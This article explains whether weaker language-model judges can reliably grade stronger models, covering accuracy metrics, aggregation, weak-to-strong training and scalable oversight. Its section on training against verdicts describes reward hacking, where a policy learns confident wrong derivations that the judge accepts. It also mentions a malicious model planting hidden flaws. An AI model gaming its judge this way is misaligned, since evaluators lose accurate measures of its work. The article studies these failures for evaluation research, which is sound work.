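# Judging AI models that are stronger than the judge

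## What it means to judge a stronger model

A language-model judge is a language model that grades or compares the outputs of another model. It reads the question, the answer and marking instructions, then returns a score, a preference or a written critique. This practice is called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). It spread widely after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with one another.

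Developers turned to AI judges to assess open-ended text quickly. Human marking is slow and expensive, and markers disagree. Older automatic metrics compare an output with a fixed reference text, which works better for translation than for essays or advice. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers now use judges' verdicts to compare models, filter machine-written training data, and train models through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and a reward strengthens whatever earned a high score.

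In many of these uses, the model being graded (the evaluated model) is better at the task than the judge. Researchers disagree about how much that matters.

### Grading one answer, comparing two

In the simplest set-up, the judge sees one answer. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, gave judges school maths problems, each with a proposed solution, and asked them to answer yes or no to whether the final answer was correct. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter, and the task was to find the total. The evaluated model correctly found that they drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41. The judge accepted the answer, with a score of 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1.

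That judge had nearly five times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size) as the model it was grading. Judges make mistakes about weaker models too, so a single error by a weak judge matters less than whether errors become more frequent as the evaluated model improves.

In the other common set-up, the judge compares two answers. It can pick the better one and still miss an error in it. Zheng and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, then asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. One model replied with near-identical phrases about the money supply. The other wrote a paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the second answer and described it as relevant and accurate. That answer was clearly better, but it said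 that bond purchases may push mortgage rates up, which is backwards.

Comparing answers in pairs scales poorly because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, while grading answers one at a time can miss small differences between two good answers. In either format, a developer may also show the judge a reference answer that is known to be correct. The judge's task then becomes closer to checking whether two answers match. Reference-free judging is harder and more important, because people mostly want a judge for questions where nobody has the answers yet.

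### When the evaluated model is the stronger one

The most common case is a new release. A team keeps last year's judge because replacing it would shift the scores and spoil comparisons with earlier results, but the new model outperforms that judge. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies judges given extra training on older models' answers, and uses the term "future-proofing" for how well they grade newer models. The gap between generations can be large. On olympiad-style maths problems, the older models in the study solved 17% to 26% at a single attempt, and the newer ones solved 42% to 50%. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) uses the term "evaluation frontier" for the setting where the models being assessed are new and probably better than the judge in some respects. People most want cheap evaluation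 in this setting, because human experts also struggle to keep up.

In the second case, a developer uses a small judge to save money. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports a test in which 1,802 judge calls cost more than twice as much as the file conversions they assessed. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) used three judges whose prices differed 10- to 17-fold, and found that the material they gave the judge mattered more than the choice of judge. A developer who reads that result will be inclined to choose the cheapest one.

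Training creates a third case. A model in training whose reward comes from a judge's verdicts is called a policy. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) expect that developers may naturally use a previous-generation model to train the next one. They imitate this in an experiment with two Google models, in which a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy learns from the verdicts of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge stays fixed while the policy improves, so the difference in ability between them changes during training.

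The last case is the strongest model of the day, which has no stronger model to judge it. In December 2026 the leading public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with Google's Gemini 4 models close behind. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard test sets) into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record score of 174 for Fable 5.2, up from the previous high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) places both models at the top of the index. In October Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a score of 166 for Gemini 4 Argon. The order depends on the test, and *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional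 tasks.

The public models available to grade Fable 5.2 are Fable 5.2 itself, rivals at about the same level, and weaker models. Using Fable 5.2 to grade itself is a known problem because judges tend to favour their own outputs. *Beyond Leaderboards* recommends a judge from a different family for comparisons between vendors. The remaining judges are at best about as strong as Fable 5.2.

### Three senses of "stronger"

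"Stronger" can refer to general capability, which the Epoch index measures and for which many studies substitute a model's size or release date. It can also refer to accuracy on the task, usually measured by solving accuracy, the share of problems a model answers correctly when it has to produce the answer itself. Or it can mean that one model gets a particular problem right and the other does not.

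In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) state exactly how the second and third senses are related. They define a model's pass rate on a problem as the probability that one attempt succeeds, and estimate it from 64 attempts. The model's accuracy on a dataset is the average of its pass rates on the problems, so two models with the same accuracy may succeed on quite different problems.

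The senses come apart in practice, as the first two rows below show. The third is an invented pair.

| Judge | Evaluated model | Where the judge is weaker | Where it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | General capability: 164 to 166 on the Epoch index | Software engineering: 167 to 164 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy, before training | General capability: a smaller model of a lower tier | Contest-style maths: about 66% solved, the policy slightly less |
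| A model that solves 60 of 100 problems | A model that solves 70 of the same 100 | Accuracy on the task | The 10 problems that only the judge solves |

The figures in the first row come from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and predate the score of 169 that Epoch later gave Astra. Fable 5.1 would count as the weaker judge on the general index, but it looks like the stronger one for grading code. In the second row, from Kenton and colleagues, the judge starts with a small lead on the task and loses it after a little training. Its general weakness shows up as a lower limit on how well it can do the task.

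Suppose both models in the invented pair solve the same 50 problems. The judge alone solves another 10, the evaluated model alone solves another 20, and neither solves the remaining 20. The judge scores ten points lower but can still help on the 10 problems that only it solves. The size of that group for real models is an empirical question. Dorner and colleagues cite earlier work on image and text classifiers suggesting that it may be small, because a better classifier tends to get right nearly everything the worse one does.

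Calling a judge "weaker" is therefore not very informative unless the report specifies in what sense. One of Wang's judges had 39% as many parameters as the policy it graded, but solved 58.5% of the test problems, compared with the policy's 61%. Wang rightly declines to treat the pair as a clean test of a weaker judge.

### Measuring a judge's accuracy

Scoring a judge requires ground truth, which is the correct verdict on each answer. It can come from an answer key, a program or trusted experts. Suppose an evaluated model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right, and a judge grades all 100 answers without access to the ground truth.

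| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Answer is wrong | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The true positive rate is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, here 63 of 70, or 90%. The true negative rate is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, here 18 of 30, or 60%. The agreement rate is the share of all verdicts that match the ground truth, here 63 plus 18 of 100, or 81%.

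Judge bias is the average score the judge gives a model minus that model's true score. The judge accepted 75 answers and 70 were correct, so the bias is +5 percentage points. Anyone who published the judge's raw acceptance rate would overstate the model's accuracy by that much, a problem that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) treats at length. Dorner and colleagues write the same quantity as a formula. With b for the model's true score, TPR for the true positive rate and TNR for the true negative rate,

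judge bias = (1 − TNR)(1 − b) − (1 − TPR)b.

The first term measures wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second measures correct answers that it rejects. In the example, they are 0.12 and 0.07.

The formula implies that a judge with fixed error rates can understate how much a model has improved. If the same judge, with the same two rates, grades a better model that gets 90 of 100 answers right, it accepts 81 of the 90 correct answers and 4 of the 10 wrong ones, 85 in all. The bias is now −5 points, so the judge underestimates this model after overestimating the first, and a true improvement of 20 points looks like one of 10. The agreement rate rises from 81% to 87%, although the judge is no better at telling right from wrong, because more of the answers are correct and it judges correct answers more accurately than wrong ones.

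Studies report agreement more often than any other figure, but it limits bias only loosely. A judge with 81% agreement gets 19 verdicts in 100 wrong. Its bias would be +19 points if all 19 errors were wrong answers it accepted, and −19 points if all were correct answers it rejected. Dorner and colleagues prove that the bias can be as large as the disagreement rate in either direction, provided that the evaluated model gives enough wrong answers for the judge to accept or enough correct ones for it to reject.

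Later experiments use two measures that are less sensitive to the mix of right and wrong answers. AUC (area under the curve) applies to judges that give graded scores. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) defines it this way for accepted and non-accepted attempts at contest problems. The Matthews correlation coefficient applies to yes-or-no verdicts. It is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the ground truth over all four cells of the table, with 0 for no relation and 1 for perfect agreement. It is 0.53 for the first model above and 0.42 for the second, even though the second has the higher agreement rate. Kenton and colleagues chose the coefficient partly because it is less affected than accuracy when one kind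 of answer dominates, and partly because it counts errors in both directions.

Studies also differ in how they measure the capability gap, which is how much better the evaluated model is than the judge at the task. Some compare the two models' solving accuracies. Wang compares the judge's skill at grading with the policy's skill at solving, after converting both to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), a scale that stretches differences near 0 and 1. For a judge with an AUC of 0.844 and a policy that solves 33% of problems, the gap is 1.69 − (−0.71) = 2.40. This figure is positive because it measures the judge's lead, the reverse of the usual direction, and it can't be compared directly with a percentage-point difference in solving accuracy.

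In the worked example, the judge's true positive and true negative rates stayed fixed while the evaluated model improved. It is disputed whether a judge's accuracy falls in practice as the evaluated model surpasses it and, if so, why and by how much. A stronger model may make errors that are harder to spot, and it may give correct answers that the judge rejects because it cannot follow them. But checking an answer is often easier than finding one, so a judge may stay accurate on problems well beyond those it could solve itself.

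## The case that weaker judges fail

Some researchers doubt that a weaker judge can reliably grade a stronger model, because they think a judge can grade an answer only about as well as it can do the task itself. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, see an "emerging evaluator gap" because "judge competence is not reliably above that of the models being evaluated". Dorner and colleagues supply some of the mathematics behind this view. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), has argued more broadly on the forum LessWrong that people often cannot check the work they delegate. The argument is about human buyers and supervisors, but it also applies to a model that grades another model.

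Put together, the argument has five premises:

1. A judge without a reference answer works out its own answer and compares.
2. The mistakes that a stronger model still makes are mostly ones that the judge cannot see.
3. The judge's errors are systematic, so more verdicts do not average them away.
4. Training a model on the verdicts, or selecting models by them, seeks out those errors.
5. Checking an answer is not so much easier than producing one that it makes up for the judge's lack of ability.

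If all five claims hold, a judge's scores stop reflecting the evaluated model's ability once that model becomes stronger than the judge, and collecting more verdicts does not fix the scores. If checking work were much easier than doing it, a judge could grade models well above its own level, and the rest of the argument would matter much less.

### The judge's own answer as the key

Suppose a judge can answer 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A answers 80 correctly and model B answers 90, and both get right every question that the judge gets right. The judge marks each model by checking whether its answers match the judge's own. It accepts both models' answers to the 70 questions it got right. On the other 30 questions the judge is wrong, so it accepts only wrong answers, 20 from model A and 10 from model B. Model A scores 90 and model B scores 80.

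The judge has reversed the true order, and a model loses a point for every correct answer beyond the judge's own 70. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens when questions have two possible answers and the models get right everything the judge does. With more possible answers, the reversal may be incomplete because a model can give a different wrong answer from the judge's, but the judge still rejects every correct answer that differs from its own.

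Real judges rarely work this mechanically. A judge sees the proposed solution and may follow a good argument to a conclusion it would not have reached alone. The premise therefore holds only if judges usually stick to their own opinion on hard problems. Ballon and colleagues extend the worry to judges that have a reference answer, since it can take skill to tell whether two mathematical expressions are equal.

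### Mistakes that the judge cannot see

A judge that marks down good answers underrates strong models, but it may also overrate them by missing their errors. Suppose the same judge grades a weaker model that answers 50 questions correctly, all of them among the 70 the judge gets right. The judge can correctly answer 20 of the 50 questions the weaker model gets wrong, so its true negative rate on that model is 40%. Model B gets only 10 questions wrong, but the judge gets all 10 wrong as well, so its true negative rate on model B is zero.

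The rate is zero only because model B solves every problem the judge solves. Any problem that only the judge could solve would raise it.

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, thinks evaluation is generally easier than generation, but he grants in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that humans would struggle to evaluate an entire code base written by a model, because it might contain many subtle bugs. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* uses the term "post-comprehension regime" for a future in which humans find it increasingly hard to write tasks that separate the best models, supply accurate answers or evaluate complex solutions. It would then also be hard to measure a judge's errors, because the ground truth would be missing.

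In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth expects that anyone who researched an ordinary household object in depth would usually find it worse than it should be, in ways the buyer had not noticed but would have paid to fix. Wentworth concludes from this that "the delegator's incompetence is a major bottleneck to delegation going well in practice". Wentworth contrasts this with the view of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, whom Wentworth understands to think that checking solutions is generally easy.

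One commenter objected that anybody could find an improvement to almost anything with enough research, so the claim needs to specify how much effort the buyer puts in. The commenter's own research into popular products had mostly turned up hidden strengths. The example illustrates what kind of flaw survives inspection, but it is weak evidence of how common such flaws are.

### Errors that do not average out

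When a judge's errors have a common cause, they do not cancel out in an average the way careless slips in both directions may. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists sensitivity to the wording of the prompt, a preference for answers in a certain position and "knowledge bias" among the systematic errors of judges. It adds that most evaluation pipelines either treat the verdicts as ground truth or apply rough corrections, such as combining verdicts from several prompts. But a judge that does not know a fact will probably be wrong about it under every prompt.

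Adding questions does not help much either. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, splits the error in comparing models into parts, using a method from educational testing. One part arises because some questions happen to suit some models, with variance σ²(model, question). Another arises because some judges happen to favour some models, with variance σ²(model, judge). Leaving aside two noise terms that also shrink as the number of questions grows,

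error variance = σ²(model, question) / number of questions + σ²(model, judge) / number of judges.

The second term does not depend on the number of questions. Suppose the variances are 1 and 0.04 and there is a single judge. With 25 questions, the error variance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. With 2,500 questions, it is 0.0004 + 0.04 = 0.0404, so using a hundred times as many questions only about halves the error variance. Adding a second judge would then nearly halve it again.

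One remedy that follows from Anand's formula is to use more judges. Anand also found that the judge term almost disappears when judges compare pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time. But both remedies only reduce errors that differ between judges. If every judge underrates the same model for the same reason, the method counts the shared error as a real difference between models. A panel of weaker judges could agree closely and still be wrong, which is the case that matters most when no stronger judge exists.

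### Training on the verdicts

So far the evaluated model has taken no account of the judge, but training on the judge's verdicts makes the model adapt to them. Suppose a policy solves 50 of 100 problems and the judge accepts all 50 correct answers. The policy gives short wrong answers to the other 50, and the judge accepts 10% of these, for a score of 55. If the judge would accept 40% of wrong answers that came with a long, confident derivation, training pushes the policy towards writing such derivations. Its score rises to 70 while it still solves 50 problems.

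This is an example of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better. The judge's true negative rate has fallen from 90% to 60% even though the judge has not changed. Error rates measured before training may therefore be a poor guide to the judge's accuracy afterwards. The danger should grow with the capability gap, because a weaker judge has more errors to exploit and a stronger policy is better able to find them. Kenton and colleagues' set-up, with a fixed judge and an improving policy, is the natural place to look for this effect.

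Selection has the same effect, though a weaker one. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring of 20 versions of a model is partly selecting for versions whose mistakes the judge misses. The model does not need to intend to deceive for any of this to happen. In Wentworth's example, manufacturers leave hidden flaws in place because customers who do not notice a flaw will not pay more to have it removed. A model in training may also add flaws, if the judge prefers answers with those flaws more often.

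### Is checking easier than doing?

In everyday life, checking an answer seems easier than finding one. For example, testing a password is quicker than guessing it. Computer scientists formalize this intuition with two classes of problems. P is roughly the class that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

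Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the intuition that verification is easier than generation amounts to saying that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation".

The post's counterexample is the halting problem, which asks whether a computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Writing a program that stops is trivial, since one line that prints a word will do. Checking whether somebody else's program stops can be much harder. For example, a short program could search through all positive whole numbers a, b and c and all whole-number exponents n above 2, and stop if it finds aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. It stops only if Fermat's Last Theorem is false. Before the theorem was proved in the 1990s, checking this program would have required solving a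 problem that had been open for more than three centuries. No method can determine for every program whether it stops.

The example works because the writer can keep to programs they understand, while the checker has to check whatever they are given. A judge is in the checker's position, and a stronger model is likely to give it kinds of answers the judge would never have written.

Commenters on the post reasonably objected that a checker can send back any program whose behaviour is unclear and ask for a simpler one, or for a proof. How hard it is to check an answer depends on what comes with it, as another example from the discussion shows. It is easy to multiply the primes 7,907 and 7,919 to get 62,615,533. Someone given only the product must search for the factors to confirm that it is the product of two primes, but has far less to do if the factors are provided too.

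Sending work back helps only when the reviewer knows that it has not understood the work. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* distinguishes outputs that leave the reviewer unsure from outputs that the reviewer wrongly believes are correct. The commenter considers only the second kind risky and expects it to be rare with a good reviewer. Much of the dispute about weaker judges is about whether it stays rare when the reviewer is less able than the author of the work.

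The halting problem shows that checking is not always easier than doing, so anyone who relies on a weaker judge has to show that it is easier for the task at hand. The result does not imply that checking is hard for the maths answers, essays and code that judges grade.

### The benchmark as a triple

Ballon and colleagues therefore recommend treating benchmarks as "triplets (dataset, model, judge)". Another judge may score the same answers differently, and a plateau in scores may reflect the judge's limits rather than the models', yet leaderboards usually present a score as a fact about a model on a dataset. Ballon and colleagues also call for an "evaluator margin", meaning the judge should be reliably more competent than the models it grades. Where nobody can guarantee that, they recommend redundancy, such as several judges for disputed answers.

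Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, cite them for the point that "judge reliability can itself become a bottleneck as models advance". Anand similarly argues that reliability depends on the benchmark, the judges its users accept, and the grading procedure.

Other projects follow the rule in their record-keeping, though they may not have taken it from Ballon and colleagues. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) presents software that makes the judge a separate setting and files each run under the dataset, the two competing models and the judge. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for evaluation results that can store the judge's name and prompt. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026) warns against mixing scores from different judges in one leaderboard. *K-Bench* (2026) reports how far one of its three judges differs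 from the other two on each model, and *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) gives maths results for every pairing of model and judge.

These projects accept that scores depend on the judge, which is a more limited claim than saying that weaker judges fail. Lushtaku and colleagues, for example, worry mainly about reproducibility, because companies can update or retire a commercial judge without warning. *Interactive Benchmarks* uses a single judge for its main results, partly because switching judges changed the models' scores more than their ranking.

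### What would refute the premises

Some of the argument is logic or arithmetic, but each premise also makes a claim about how models behave that experiments could overturn.

| Premise | Kind of claim | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge relies on its own answer | Empirical | Judges tell right answers from wrong ones about as well on problems they cannot solve as on problems they can |
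| The stronger model's remaining mistakes escape the judge | Empirical | On the same problems, judges reject a strong model's wrong answers as often as a weak model's |
| The judge's errors do not average out | Arithmetic if the errors lean the same way; whether they do is empirical | Judged scores approach the true scores as testers add questions or judges |
| Training and selection seek out the errors | Empirical | A policy's true score keeps rising in step with its judged score, even in long training runs |
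| Checking is not much easier than doing | Logical as a denial of a general law; empirical for any given task | A judge grades a task accurately without outside help, although it solves few of the problems itself |

Comparing strong and weak models on the same problems is important because a strong model's wrong answers come mostly from hard problems. A judge that misses many of these errors may be failing because the problems are hard rather than because the model is strong.

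The argument also depends on some premises more than others. If judges can grade accurately well beyond their own level, most of the argument fails, and training has fewer errors to exploit. If only the claim about averaging is false, a weaker judge is merely imprecise, and a developer can compensate with more questions or more judges.

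## The case that weaker judges can suffice

People who think a weaker judge can be good enough usually start by claiming that checking an answer is much easier than producing one. They also argue that a judge's errors matter less over many questions, that developers can replace judges as models improve, and that a judge can get help from the model it grades.

### Evaluation is easier than generation

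*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, a 2022 essay by Jan Leike, gives five grounds for optimism, one of which is that checking work is easier than doing it. Leike wanted AI systems to do alignment research while humans checked the results, which makes sense only if checking takes much less effort than doing the research. The essay supports the claim with the analogy to NP problems and then with everyday examples. Spectators who could never play professional football can tell which side is ahead. Shoppers can compare phones they could not build, and employers can assess their staff in much less time than the work takes.

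Leike's most relevant example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. By Leike's estimate, a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet review committees agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Much of that agreement would be expected by chance, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Peer review is good evidence that checking takes less time than writing, but because reviewers are roughly as skilled as authors, it doesn't show that checking takes less skill, which a weaker judge would need.

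Checking a solution to an NP problem usually takes less work and less skill than finding one. A child who cannot solve a sudoku can still check a finished grid by following a short routine. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) extends the claim about skill to language. It proposes that writing requires planning over long stretches of text, while evaluation mostly requires spotting inconsistencies and factual errors, so a much smaller model may be able to do it. The evidence is that the internal states of small models contain usable signals of an answer's quality. A small judge may therefore hold more information about quality than its written verdicts suggest, but only developers who can read its internal states can use that information.

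### Which tasks fit

The analogy fits when a question states the conditions an answer must meet and the judge can test each one with a short procedure. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the examples of sudoku and of search puzzles that may take hundreds of web pages to solve but only a quick search to confirm. For other tasks, checking takes about as much work as solving. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers means adding them again, and following someone else's data-processing script can take as long as writing one. Checking can also take longer than producing the answer, as when someone checks every statement in an essay or spends years testing a diet that anyone could propose in a sentence.

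Different answers to the same question can be easier or harder to check. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, points out that it is typically easier to prove that a solution exists than that none does. For example, if a model proposes a meeting time for eight people, the judge only has to check that time in eight calendars, but if the model answers that no time suits everyone, the judge has to check every slot.

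Preparation can also make checking easier. Wei notes that an answer key makes a contest maths problem trivial to grade, and that good test cases do the same for some coding problems. But a program can often do the checking in such cases, which makes a language model judge unnecessary. Developers use judges largely for essays, advice and reports, where the analogy is weakest. It is harder to say whether the analogy holds for maths solutions that a judge can follow step by step, or for code that it can read but not run. Leike considers it an open question whether reviewing code is easier than writing it when the reviewer may not run it.

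Leike gives other exceptions. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and answers designed to deceive may be much harder to check than honest ones. For example, a malicious model could plant a hidden flaw in another model by controlling only the random numbers used in its training, and a reviewer who did not know the trick would miss it.

Even where checking an answer is easier than producing one, it may not be easier by enough for a weaker judge to suffice. *Note on something from the superalignment section* raises this objection to plans for automating alignment research, distinguishing a "non-zero amount easier" from an advantage large enough to change what is possible. Experimenters can test this directly on a given task by having a judge assess answers to problems it cannot solve itself. If it accepted wrong answers about as often as right ones, the case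 for weaker judges would fail on that task.

### Many noisy verdicts

A judge that is often wrong about individual answers may still rank models correctly. Suppose model A gives the better answer on 55% of prompts and model B on the other 45%, and a judge picks the better answer 70% of the time, whichever model wrote it. The judge picks A correctly on 0.7 × 55% = 38.5% of prompts and mistakenly on 0.3 × 45% = 13.5%, so A's observed win rate is 52%. The judge's errors shrink A's lead from 10 points to 4, but A still ranks first.

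Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the general formula, which applies both to win rates and to the grading of single answers. For a judge that is equally accurate whichever model is better, with p for A's true win rate and a for the judge's accuracy,

observed win rate = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a).

The observed lead is therefore the true lead multiplied by 2a − 1, here 0.4. If the judge's accuracy a is above 0.5, this factor is positive, so the better model stays ahead.

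A tester needs enough prompts to detect the smaller lead. With 500 prompts, the standard error of the win rate (the typical size of its chance variation) is about 2.2 points. A's rate is only 2 points above even, or 0.9 standard errors, which could easily be luck. With 5,000 prompts, the standard error falls to 0.7 points, so the same 2 points are 2.8 standard errors. A perfect judge would give the same confidence with about 800 prompts, so the noisy judge needs roughly six times as many. Using the noisy judge may still be worthwhile if prompts are plentiful and the judge is cheap.

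*Judging the Judges* (2024) compared a consistently harsh judge to a strict teacher, who gives everyone low marks but may still rank the class correctly. Some of its judges ranked nine models about as well as GPT-4 Turbo did, although they agreed less with human markers on individual answers. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove that, given unlimited questions, a single judge can recover the true order if it marks answers as simply right or wrong, does better than chance, and has the same error rates for every model.

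The proof does not extend to scales with more than two marks. Suppose answers deserve 1, 2 or 3 points, and a judge marks accurately except that it gives 3 to every answer that deserves 2. A model whose answers all deserve 2 gets an average of 3. A model with 45% of answers deserving 1 and 55% deserving 3 deserves an average of 2.1 and gets it. The judge ranks the worse model first, even though it marks both models' answers in the same way.

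This argument assumes that the judge's errors do not depend on which model wrote the answer. Even a small difference in how accurately it judges the two models can reverse the result for A and B. Suppose the judge recognises A's better answers 67% of the time and B's better answers 73% of the time. Its overall accuracy is still almost 70%, but A's observed win rate is now 0.55 × 0.67 + 0.45 × 0.27 = 49%, so B appears to be ahead. More prompts would only make the tester more confident of the wrong order. Epidemiologists see the same problem with medical tests that work better in one group of patients than in another. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applies their result to judges. The bias in a comparison depends on the difference between the two groups' errors, so good overall accuracy does not rule it out.

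In practice the assumption often fails. Fiedler had judges grade answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject exam benchmark, and measured each judge by Youden's index, the true positive rate plus the true negative rate minus 1. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09, barely better than guessing, on answers by Gemma 3 12B. On maths questions the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested three judges on coding tasks and four on customer-service tasks. In every case the judge's errors depended on which AI agent had done the work, even when the task and outcome were the same.

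*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a pattern that is especially problematic for weaker judges. When one model's answers were used as the answer key to grade other models, it overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones.

Adding judges does not reliably make up for their weakness. If five judges were each right 70% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right 84% of the time. But *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found that a five-judge majority did no better than the best single judge, because the judges tended to disagree with human voters on the same cases.

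In Li's version of the formula, however, unequal errors reverse the order only if the distortion exceeds the true difference multiplied by Youden's index. A judge with an index of 0.4 can tolerate up to 4 points of distortion when the models are 10 points apart, and up to 16 when they are 40 apart. The aggregation argument is therefore much safer for models that are far apart than for close rivals. To refute it for widely separated models as well, an experiment would have to show judges ranking clearly better models below clearly worse ones, even as the number of prompts grew.

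### Learning from a weaker model's labels

An older result from training often makes people optimistic about noisy supervision. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained small models on correct labels, had them label new examples, and trained much larger models on those labels, mistakes included. They measured success by the "performance gap recovered". If the weak supervisor scores 60%, and the strong model scores 80% after training on correct labels but 70% after training on the weak labels, the strong model has recovered half the gap.

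The students almost always outperformed their supervisors. On language classification tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also reinforced its confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the supervisor's labels. But on the task closest to judging, predicting which of several chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

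Burns and colleagues explain the gains by what the strong student model has learned before it sees any labels. The labels only have to indicate which of its abilities to use. The supervisors' errors were not random, and the students copied some of them, though larger students copied fewer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) analyzes the same effect in terms of complementary knowledge, which could explain how a student with 60% accuracy learns from a supervisor with 70% accuracy and reaches 75%.

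A student model can learn to ignore its supervisor's wrong labels, but a benchmark score adds up all the judge's verdicts, including the wrong ones. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) shows that a student's improvement over its supervisor can be measured by how far it departs from the supervisor's labels. When a judge grades by its own opinion, the evaluated model loses a mark for each such departure. Burns and colleagues also left out the step in which a policy trains against the resulting reward model, so their results do not address reward hacking. Their experiment supports using weak labels to draw out a strong model's knowledge, which is different from trusting a weak model's marks.

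### Judges that improve too

Burns and colleagues also tried training in several steps, with each model labelling data for a slightly larger one. On chess puzzles, accuracy kept rising with the size of the final model, whereas it had levelled off when the smallest model labelled the final model's data directly. The method helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on predicting preferences.

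The corresponding argument about judges is that each new model can judge the next one, so no judge has to grade a model far ahead of it. Leike takes a similar view of safeguards in general in the January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*. Leike expects AI systems to become capable alignment researchers through many small improvements, which means that "we can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models". Anthropic already uses a judge in this way. One model tries to draw another into misbehaving, and a separate judge scores the result. Leike describes this as very imperfect but the best measure of alignment so far.

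It is hard to establish that the new judge is better on work that nobody can check. If the old judge decides, its blind spots may pass to its successor. A commenter on the essay sees a related problem in automated research, where closely related models make the same mistakes and so cannot provide the independent criticism that corrects errors in human science. Leike is more hopeful now than ever before, but still reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks" after a good part of a year's work on them.

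This argument would be wrong if judges improved too slowly to keep up with the models they grade. Each new judge would then grade old models' answers more accurately than the last judge did, but judges' accuracy on the models of their own day would keep falling.

### Help from the stronger model

A judge can get help from AI systems. Researchers call methods that use AI systems to help supervise other AI systems "scalable oversight". In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike presents these methods as building on the fact that evaluation is already easier than generation. For example, instead of searching a whole program for bugs, a judge can ask the stronger model to point to one and check only that spot. Debate, in which models argue for and against an answer, relies on the same idea.

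Some early evidence was encouraging. Leike cites an experiment in which people found 50% more flaws with the help of a model's critiques, although the model was not superhuman. Such help requires the model to disclose the flaws it can detect. OpenAI researchers compared the flaws a model could recognise with those it would name when asked. The gap was surprisingly small, but it did not shrink as models grew. The case for assistance would fail if judges graded no better with a stronger model's help than without it, or if the stronger model persuaded them to accept wrong answers.

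A model may also be right without being able to show why. Suppose its code depends on a very large number being prime. A critic who doubts this would have to find a factor, which may be infeasible. Cook notes that a prime number can come with a certificate that is quick to verify, but a model that accurately predicts a drug's effects might have no comparable evidence to offer. Leike proposes rejecting whatever the model cannot support, even though this means losing some good work.

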